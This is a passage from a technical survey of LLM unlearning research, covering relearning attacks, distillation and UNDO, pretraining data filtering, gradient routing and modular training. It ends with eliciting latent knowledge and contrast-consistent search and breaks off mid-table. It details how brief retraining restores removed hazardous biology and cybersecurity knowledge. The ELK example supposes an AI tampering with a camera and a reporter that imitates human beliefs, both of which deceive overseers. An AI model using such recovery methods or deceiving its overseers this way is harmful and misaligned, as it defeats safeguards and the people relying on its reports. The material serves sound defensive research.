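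Fan and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B, which correctly answers about 64% of WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. The table shows its accuracy after retraining on samples from the forget set.

| Retraining | NPO | NPO + SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 samples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 samples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 samples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 samples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

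Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) slows the recovery but doesn't stop it. Three passes over 20 samples restored about as much knowledge with SAM as one pass did without it. Four other ways of smoothing the loss, such as adding random noise to the weights during training, also helped, which supports the idea that a sharp loss makes recovery easier. SAM also reduced recovery when the retraining text was news, math problems or film reviews.

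Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, use a related idea but perturb the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the weights. They report that their method resists retraining better than RMU. The RMU model's accuracy on the forget set rose to about 48% after retraining on only ten samples.

Longer retraining largely removes the protection from SAM. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied NPO with SAM to Llama-3.1-8B and then retrained the model for 100 passes on some of the forgotten facts. Its accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions returned to 57.7%, compared with 57.6% before unlearning.

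Sharpness also doesn't determine which way the weights move. In a steep enough region, even a random change might restore the knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined the direction of movement in small networks that researchers can interpret directly. Fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the weights almost exactly parallel to the direction of the erasure, which suggests that the unrelated material shares features with the erased concept and that training restores them.

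### Changes in shared directions

Xiao and colleagues looked for those shared features in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on the forget set, and many minor components accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but reversed much less of the change in the minor components.

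They derive this pattern from a simplified model in which activations respond linearly to changes in the weights. If σ_k² is the variance along component k, the share of the change that T relearning steps undo is about

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where c is a constant. Suppose c σ_k² is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. After ten steps, relearning has undone 99% of the change in the first and 5% of the change in the second. More training may not close the gap. Dominant components carry features that many texts share, so different examples push them the same way. Minor components carry details of individual examples, and their pushes tend to cancel out.

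The remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the mean activation and the largest components before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ_k (h · v_k) v_k

Here h is an activation and the sum runs over the K directions v_k to leave unchanged. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which uses a loss that pushes the MLPs' outputs toward right angles with their original values. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier method that filters shared directions out of the gradient. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions before and after retraining on the other questions, for 100 passes on WMDP and 30 on Years. Guessing scores about 25%.

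| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.7 → 57.7 | 29.2 → 61.9 | 25.8 → 62.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
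| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With the last combination, little of the removed knowledge returned, and the model's MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU alone did little. But CIR also steers unlearning away from shared directions, so the results still favor avoiding them. In a control on cybersecurity, leaving alone 32 random directions instead of the top 32 gave 37.6% after retraining, about the same as CIR without MCU, which also supports this approach.

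The same combination worked on two other models. After retraining, Gemma2-9B scored 24.3% on cybersecurity and 28.1% on biology, and Qwen3-8B scored 36.4% and 26.1%. The differences between the best methods are hard to interpret because the held-out sets had only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. A different attack might also recover more of the removed knowledge.

### Sentence form

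Neither sharpness nor dominant components predicts exactly which harmless text will restore removed knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that related text, which usually means text on the same topic, restores it better than gibberish does. Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that sentence form matters more than topic.

Researchers made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors, then trained it on one of two relearning sets and tested whether it could give the authors' full names from details such as their place and date of birth. One set asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. In one comparison, the first set restored no names in 47 steps, while the second restored 20% after 11 steps and 80% after 23. Neither set led an oracle model trained without the ten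 authors to produce any of their names, so the restored names must have come from knowledge that remained in the model after unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues trace this to the structure of the answers. In TOFU, an answer might consist of a template, "The full name of the author is", followed by the name itself. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the template much more than on the name. When they supplied the template as the start of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from producing the words that lead up to the name, and any text with the same template could reverse that.

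They also tested knowledge from pretraining. After making Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter trivia, they fine-tuned it on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as when Frodo Baggins was born. Its Harry Potter answers improved greatly. Fine-tuning on a text about the Harry Potter characters helped little, even though the text fully or partly answered half the test questions. The model fine-tuned on trivia sometimes scored higher than the original model, so part of its gain probably came from learning how to answer trivia questions.

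A third test used a copy of a biochemistry text with nonsense in place of the key terms. The copy restored almost all of the original performance, but it kept the name of the enzyme under discussion, so the topic may have contributed to the recovery.

The remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that the questions no longer share a template. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and a small open model worked nearly as well. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, none of the names came back during relearning. The model also kept more of what it knew about the other authors, because forgetting took fewer steps. However, the relearning questions still used the original wording, so it is unclear whether questions worded like the paraphrases would restore the names.

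An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that training on text closer in topic restores more of the removed knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's relearning sets differed in size, so some got more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much as passages about Harry. This counts against topic as the main cause, but it is also hard to explain by sentence form, since placeholder Latin has little in common with an English trivia question.

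### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Some models do not recover after relearning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compare a model's score E before unlearning (θ₀), after unlearning (θ_u) and after brief relearning (θ_r). Forgetting is reversible if

E(θ_u) ≪ E(θ_r) ≈ E(θ₀)

and irreversible if

E(θ_u) ≈ E(θ_r) ≪ E(θ₀)

Researchers applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B in 100 successive rounds, to simulate repeated deletion requests, and then retrained it. The table shows its next-token prediction accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

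| Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

At the lower learning rate, the model seemed ruined but recovered fully. At the higher rate, it permanently lost knowledge from both the retain set and the forget set. Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar pattern in mathematics. After six rounds of gradient ascent at the lower rate, relearning raised its score on a word-problem test from zero to 77.8%, close to the original 80.1%. After 100 rounds, the score stayed at zero despite relearning. Developers want irreversible loss confined to the forget set, but none of the settings in the main results achieved it.

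The recovered scores partly reflect new learning, because relearning could use the forget set itself. Some models ended up above their original accuracy. The activations are better evidence. Xu and colleagues compared each layer's first principal component before and after unlearning, and also used a broader measure of how similar the activations were. In reversible cases, the activations stayed close to the original or returned to it during relearning. In irreversible cases, they moved far from the original in many layers and did not return.

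Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how widely the changes spread. A small change near the output can badly damage a model's predictions but leave the features in earlier layers intact, so a little training restores the predictions. Large changes across many layers destroy the features themselves.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Sharpness and dominant components are largely compatible. Xiao and colleagues show that if unlearning moves the weights along a direction in which the relearning loss has curvature λ, the share of the change left after T steps is about

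exp(−η λ T)

Relearning therefore undoes changes faster along directions where the loss curves more steeply. SAM is meant to flatten the loss around the model's weights, while CIR, on their interpretation, makes changes where the loss is already flat. Adding SAM to CIR further reduced recovery of the removed knowledge on cybersecurity and Years, but not on biology.

Dominant components could also explain the effect of sentence form. According to Xiao and colleagues, the features these components carry include grammatical patterns, and a repeated template is such a pattern. Paraphrasing may therefore work by making the template less dominant, so that unlearning would mainly change the names.

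Findings differ on how much the choice of relearning text matters. Yoon and colleagues found that it could determine whether any names came back. Xu and colleagues found that the forget set, the retain set and unrelated text all restored the activations about equally well. Recovering names and restoring activations are different measures, and almost any normal text might repair a collapsed model without restoring a particular name. Deeb and Roger's results are harder to explain by similar sentence form, since most of the pretrained knowledge returned even though their retraining questions had a different format from the unlearned text. A shared template may matter most in datasets such as TOFU, where many answers follow the same few patterns.

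Findings also conflict on what lasting forgetting requires. Xu and colleagues conclude that it takes large, coordinated changes across many layers. But Xiao and colleagues' best models still scored close to chance on biology after retraining, with almost no loss of general ability. Those models might even count as reversible under the test based on the first principal component, because MCU is designed to leave that component alone.

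## Distilling into new weights, and models that never learned the material

An unlearned model is still built from the weights of the model that had the knowledge, which makes the knowledge easier to relearn. One way to avoid this is to discard the old weights and transfer only the model's behavior through distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to copy the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. Developers already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of large models.

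In ordinary training the target is the actual next token, while in distillation it is the full set of probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The loss is usually the KL divergence,

L = E[ Σ_v p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ) ]

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and E is the average over positions in the training text. The loss reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the text gives 1948 as the WHO's founding year, but the teacher has lost the date and spreads its probability over many years. The student then learns the teacher's spread instead of the year in the text.

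### Matching an oracle from old weights and from new ones

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used distillation to test whether a model that behaves like an oracle (a model never trained on the unwanted material) has actually lost the knowledge. For the language task, they pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same size on the English alone. They wanted to remove the bilingual model's Korean. For the arithmetic task, they used models with 300 million weights. The original learned all four operations, the oracle learned only addition and subtraction, and both also trained on ordinary English text.

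They then trained two students to match each oracle's predictions on both the material to keep and the material to forget. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The loss fell almost to zero for both students, so they responded to Korean text or multiplication problems almost exactly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues then retrained the students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and taking the best result for the attacker at each point.

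The student with the original weights relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned at close to the oracle's pace. This held at every learning rate.

This is a more serious problem for unlearning than the failures of particular methods. Gradient difference and similar methods only approximate an oracle, so their failures could come from poor imitation, which a better loss might fix. Here the imitation was nearly perfect, and the knowledge still came back quickly. Both students would count as successes under Ren and colleagues' definition of unlearning, which compares output distributions, and under TOFU's forget quality score. The outputs matched on average over the distillation text, so unusual prompts might still have revealed a difference between the students. But a developer who only compares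 outputs on ordinary text can't tell which kind of model they have.

The gradient of the loss helps explain the difference. With respect to the student's score for token v, it is p_S(v) − p_T(v), which vanishes once the predictions agree. The loss then provides no further signal to change the weights, so whatever helped the original model read Korean can remain. The student with random weights started without any such ability. It processed Korean text during distillation, but its targets were the oracle's poor guesses about that text, so it had little opportunity to learn the language.

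### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who had an oracle could simply use it, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that developers can make by applying a standard unlearning method. The procedure, called unlearn-and-distill, first suppresses the unwanted ability in the trained model and then distills the result into a randomly initialized model of the same design.

The first step used gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU. All three could suppress the ability on the surface. Maximum entropy, for example, raised loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 while loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Without distillation, the unlearned models quickly recovered the ability when retrained. The distilled students recovered it much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle.

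The result depends on how good the teacher is. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had dropped to 62%. The maximum-entropy teacher solved 1.3% of multiplication and division problems and 80% of addition and subtraction problems. Distillation helped both, but the RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the maximum-entropy teacher's student.

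A student can also learn anything its teacher's probabilities still reveal. For example, Yu and colleagues' unlearned models still ranked true personal details above false ones, and a student that copies those probabilities could learn the same ranking if the distillation text contains such details. Distillation discards knowledge that never shows in the outputs, so it works best after an unlearning method that hides the knowledge thoroughly.

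The unlearning step used labeled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the text for distillation needs no labels. The procedure does not save computation, however, because Lee and colleagues trained each student for as many steps as the original model's pretraining took.

### Damaging the weights part of the way

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues looked for a starting point between the old weights and random ones. Their method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distillation, with the undamaged version as the teacher. The damaged weights are

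θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise of the kind developers use to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to give up, and β sets the size of the noise. Setting both to 1 gives a completely new random model.

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.2. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. At these settings, which Lee and colleagues used for their main comparisons, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights and very little from the noise. They found that α mattered much more than β, and that shrinking alone (β = 0) could work. Shrinking every weight by the same factor destroys no information, because anyone who knows the factor can reverse it. With β = 0, any loss of knowledge must therefore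 happen during the repair, when training adjusts the weakened weights to match the teacher's outputs.

Lee and colleagues measured how much of the gap between plain unlearning and the oracle the method closes:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_oracle − P_unlearned)

Each P is a model's performance on the forget set after retraining. A score of 0 means UNDO resists relearning no better than plain unlearning, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the oracle. The repair continued until the student recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had gone through the pretraining data once.

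More damage made the model more robust but took more computation to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining from scratch, and with the same small number of labels as before. Sharpness-aware training and another method designed to resist relearning did considerably worse after 500 steps of retraining.

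The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues used maximum entropy or RMU to unlearn the biology or cybersecurity part of WMDP from Google's Gemma-2-2B, then applied UNDO. The model became harder to retrain in all four cases, but its MMLU score fell by nearly 5 points on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

They blame a lack of training. Google pretrained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, while the repair used 300 million, or 0.015% as many. Repairing a model damaged at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiments and 20% in the arithmetic experiments. Because they had so little training for Gemma, they limited the damage to α = 0.25. After repair, the model scored 49% on MMLU, compared with 55% before the damage. At α = 0.35 it scored 37%, and at α = 0.6 it scored 25%, the same as guessing.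 These experiments don't show that UNDO can make a large model as robust as it made the small ones, though a company with the original data and enough computing power might well do better.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The oracle in these experiments resists relearning because it was never trained on the unwanted material. Deeb and Roger considered filtering an impractical way to make such a model because pretraining datasets are so large. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed that the filtering itself can take little compute. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

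Casper and O'Brien's team built a filter with two stages. The first searches for keywords such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model compiled from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Documents with fewer than two of the listed terms, over 90% of the total, stay in the training data. The rest go to a small text classifier trained on about 198,000 examples, including hazardous and harmless biology labeled by experts. It discards documents that score above a threshold. Because the classifier reads only a small share of the data, it used about 0.8% as much computation as training a model.

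In practice, the filtering relied heavily on keywords. For the main phase of pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document the keyword search flagged, or 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only for one version of the final phase, when the model trains on a smaller, more carefully selected mix. In that version, the classifier cut the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5.0%. They chose to discard too much rather than too little, and still found no loss of ability outside biology.

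A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested for the missing knowledge with 868 questions that other models could not reliably answer from the options alone. In a second test, they took 1,076 questions from the same benchmark, many of them also in the first set, and had the model score each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test.

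They then trained the models on WMDP's biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Throughout, the filtered models substantially resisted learning the hazardous material, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. One such method was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge.

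These papers were the material the filter was meant to exclude, which made the test demanding, since it measured how hard the knowledge is to teach as well as how hard it is to recover. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could probably run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the WMDP materials were already expensive to produce and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

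A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

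Teaching the model falsehoods did not add much protection either. The same team rewrote the hazardous papers with incorrect facts and mixed them into the final phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the model's scores on the biology questions. The team suspects the altered papers still made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering may also work well only for removing knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that to help with a biological weapon, a model needs precise facts that appear in few documents, but it can learn to be rude from almost anywhere.

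### Suppressing knowledge while pretraining continues

Filtering leaves some unwanted knowledge in the training data, because documents on other subjects mention it in passing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added gradient ascent to remove more of it. They filtered out the most medical 20% of a web dataset, measured in tokens, and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents.

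They then retrained each model on medical articles from the PubMed collection and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives these counts in millions. "Token filtering" hides medical terms within documents instead of removing whole documents. The RMU column shows a filtered model with RMU applied after pretraining.

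| Model size | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering + RMU | Filtering + gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Gradient ascent during pretraining multiplied the attacker's work by 20 for the largest model. It did little harm to general ability, although the same loss ruins models when applied after training. A likely reason is that ordinary training continues between gradient ascent steps and repairs the damage to everything else.

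One variant shows again that a model's initial behavior can be misleading. Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and gradient ascent. When they used the same averages for both, the finished model seemed to know far less about medicine, but almost all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. The model also became much worse at biology.

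Even the 2.09 million tokens in the table are only 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining, and the model that had only been filtered caught up after 100,000 tokens. *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance to 300 million tokens, but it used WMDP, whose questions require particular facts. A model can get much better at predicting medical articles, the test used here, by picking up their vocabulary and style. The filtered models here also had less to catch up to, because the unfiltered models were much smaller and had trained on far less text. Neither result shows how much retraining a filtered model would need to gain real expertise.

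Gradient ascent also trains the model on the unwanted documents again, although in reverse, so the model may still carry information about the facts in them. Glarou and Jaggi measured how slowly medical knowledge returns, but this doesn't establish whether any of it remained.

### Keeping the knowledge in weights that can be deleted

Filtering works only as well as the labels behind it, because the model still learns from any hazardous document the filter misses. *Gradient routing* instead trains the model on all the data while confining the unwanted knowledge to a known part of the network, which the developer then deletes.

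*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The developer adds extra neurons to some layers before pretraining. When the model trains on text labeled as unwanted, a mask blocks or weakens updates to the original neurons in those layers, so most of the learning goes into the extra ones. After pretraining, the developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly trains the model on harmless text to repair the damage caused by the deletion.

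Gradient routing was tested on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories, to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When every such story was labeled, the model trained on filtered data resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed the knowledge better than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

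Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned to predict words about forests from the labeled stories, they also help predict those words in the unlabeled ones. The model then makes smaller errors on the unlabeled stories, which weakens the training signal that would teach the rest of the network the same thing. The extra neurons have to be active on unlabeled text for this to work. A rival design that sent unlabeled stories only through the part of the network meant for harmless text showed no such effect.

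In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, they routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deletion, repair and retraining on two documents from WMDP's biology texts, the model's loss was still 0.18 higher than before on such texts and 0.03 higher on general web text. Nearly all of the increase on the biology texts remained when they excluded the 20 tokens from the measurement, so the deleted neurons had held information about more than those words.

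### Selective gradient masking and mislabeled text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it with more realistic labels. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. It treats text in three ways:

- On text labeled as unwanted, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the set-aside weights change.
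- On text that is confidently labeled as harmless, the set-aside weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all other text, training proceeds as normal.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They defined leakage as

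leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens in training)

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because every token the filter misses has its full effect. In one run with SGTM, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of about 0.007. In the largest model tested, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 even with 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which suggests that the method may work better in larger ones, though all the models tested are very small by current standards.

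They next trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove biology, relying on the topic labels that Wikipedia's own classifier assigns to articles. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. A model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The model with the narrow filter took 325 steps, and the models with the broad filter and SGTM each took 350, or 92 million tokens.

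SGTM therefore matched the broad filter's resistance while keeping more of the related subjects. Part of its advantage may come from the model being slightly weaker overall, since its general knowledge was also a little worse. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same level of general knowledge, SGTM performed about as well as the narrow filter. It still withstood 350 steps, seven times as many as RMU's 50.

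The masking slowed learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the training computation. It also made the complete model poor at biology before any deletion. A company that wanted to offer the complete model to approved scientists would have to relax the masking, and deletion would then remove somewhat less knowledge.

### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a version designed for that purpose, called GRAM. It gives every MLP layer a small separate module for each sensitive subject. In one experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The developer can keep any combination of modules on, so one training run provides many versions of the model. Training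 five versions this way took about a fifth of the compute needed to train five separately filtered models.

In models of up to 5 billion weights, the largest size tested, GRAM behaved much like filtering the training data. It also resisted retraining on about half a million tokens of the removed subject about as well as filtering did. An existing alternative trains a model on filtered data and then adds each subject as a set of detachable weights. It did as well as GRAM when the labels were complete.

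GRAM worked best when some labels were missing. Roland and colleagues express a model's knowledge of a subject as the share of normal training that would produce the same loss, so lower is better for a removed subject. With labels on only half of the data, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and the detachable weights both scored 0.85. A score of 0.60 does not necessarily mean that removal failed, because much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and scientific style, which it learns from other text. For the same reason, the score is weak evidence of whether the model could answer a specialist's questions.

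GRAM protects a publicly released model only if the developer deletes the modules first, since anyone who has them can switch them back on. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as turning the model into an assistant, would weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports runs on models of up to 32 billion weights, but these runs train removable modules on top of a finished, frozen model, so the modules can't isolate what the model learned in pretraining.

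### Cost, labels and durability

The methods differ most in when the developer has to apply them. Distillation can start from a finished model, while the others require a new pretraining run. The table compares them, with costs given relative to ordinary pretraining.

| Method | Computation | Labels | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn-and-distill | About the same as pretraining again | Under 0.01% of the data | Close to the oracle's in the best cases |
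| UNDO | 60–80% of pretraining again | Under 0.01% of the data | Equal to the oracle's on small models; less clear on Gemma |
| Filtering | A new pretraining run, plus under 1% for the filter | A decision on every document; each miss has its full effect | Substantial through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | A new pretraining run, plus 5–6% | Labels on much of the data; misses have little effect | Equal to broad filtering: 350 steps, against 50 for RMU |

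The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each row comes from different models and a different attack. Filtering has the strongest evidence at a realistic model size. The evidence for selective gradient masking comes from models about a thirtieth as large. Its main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels, which matters most for datasets too big to label well. UNDO needs the fewest labels and can work on an existing model, but nobody has yet shown that it can fully repair a large model after damaging it enough to make the removal last.

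## Finding truth in activations with contrast-consistent search

The tests of unlearning described so far all depend on an answer key. Unsupervised elicitation deals with questions for which nobody has one.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a toy example in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People watch the predicted footage and judge whether the outcome looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look normal, but the predictor must represent the tampering in some way to predict that footage correctly.

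Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting such information. The natural approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple plans that they fully understand, in the hope that it will also answer correctly about plans they don't. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training: a direct translator, which converts the predictor's computation into terms people understand, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only on plans that fool people, and the training set has no correct labels for those. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, training will favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

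Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) instead treated elicitation as an experimental problem and looked for a method that works on existing models.

### Contrast pairs, the probe and the loss

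Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They argued that few other features in a model's activations are likely to be consistent in this way, so a probe that meets this constraint may well be tracking truth.

The method starts with a set of yes-no questions. The researcher turns each question q into a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻, exactly one of which is true. For example, x⁺ could be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ could be "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

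These activations differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS normalizes the two groups separately:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over the texts ending in "Yes", and μ⁻ is the average over those ending in "No". If half of the "Yes" texts are true, the true and false ones balance out in μ⁺, so subtracting it preserves the difference between them. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but this mattered less.

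A linear probe, of the form given earlier, turns each normalized activation into a probability p(x) that the text is true. Training chooses the probe's weights to minimize the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L_CCS = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The table compares this with other cases.

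| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training uses both losses because a probe could bring the consistency loss alone to zero by outputting 0.5 for every input, and the confidence loss alone to zero by outputting 0 for every input.

To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first case these are 0.9 and 0.8, which gives 0.85. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

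CCS sorts answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true. A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has zero loss, and so does a probe with those values swapped. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, so they used the benchmark's labels to decide which group to count as true.

Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to tell which group is true and which is false without labels, which they described as possible in principle. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The combined statement should therefore fall into the false group. This only works if the model can evaluate combined statements.

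### Results on the original models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, picking the topic of a text and choosing the more plausible ending to a story. They compared it with zero-shot answers, which they got by asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. Because models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, they calibrated these answers by moving the threshold until half of them fell on each side. As an upper limit, they trained an ordinary probe on the correct labels. The table shows the average accuracy in percent, including that of a simpler unsupervised method in the PCA column.

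| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA | Supervised probe |
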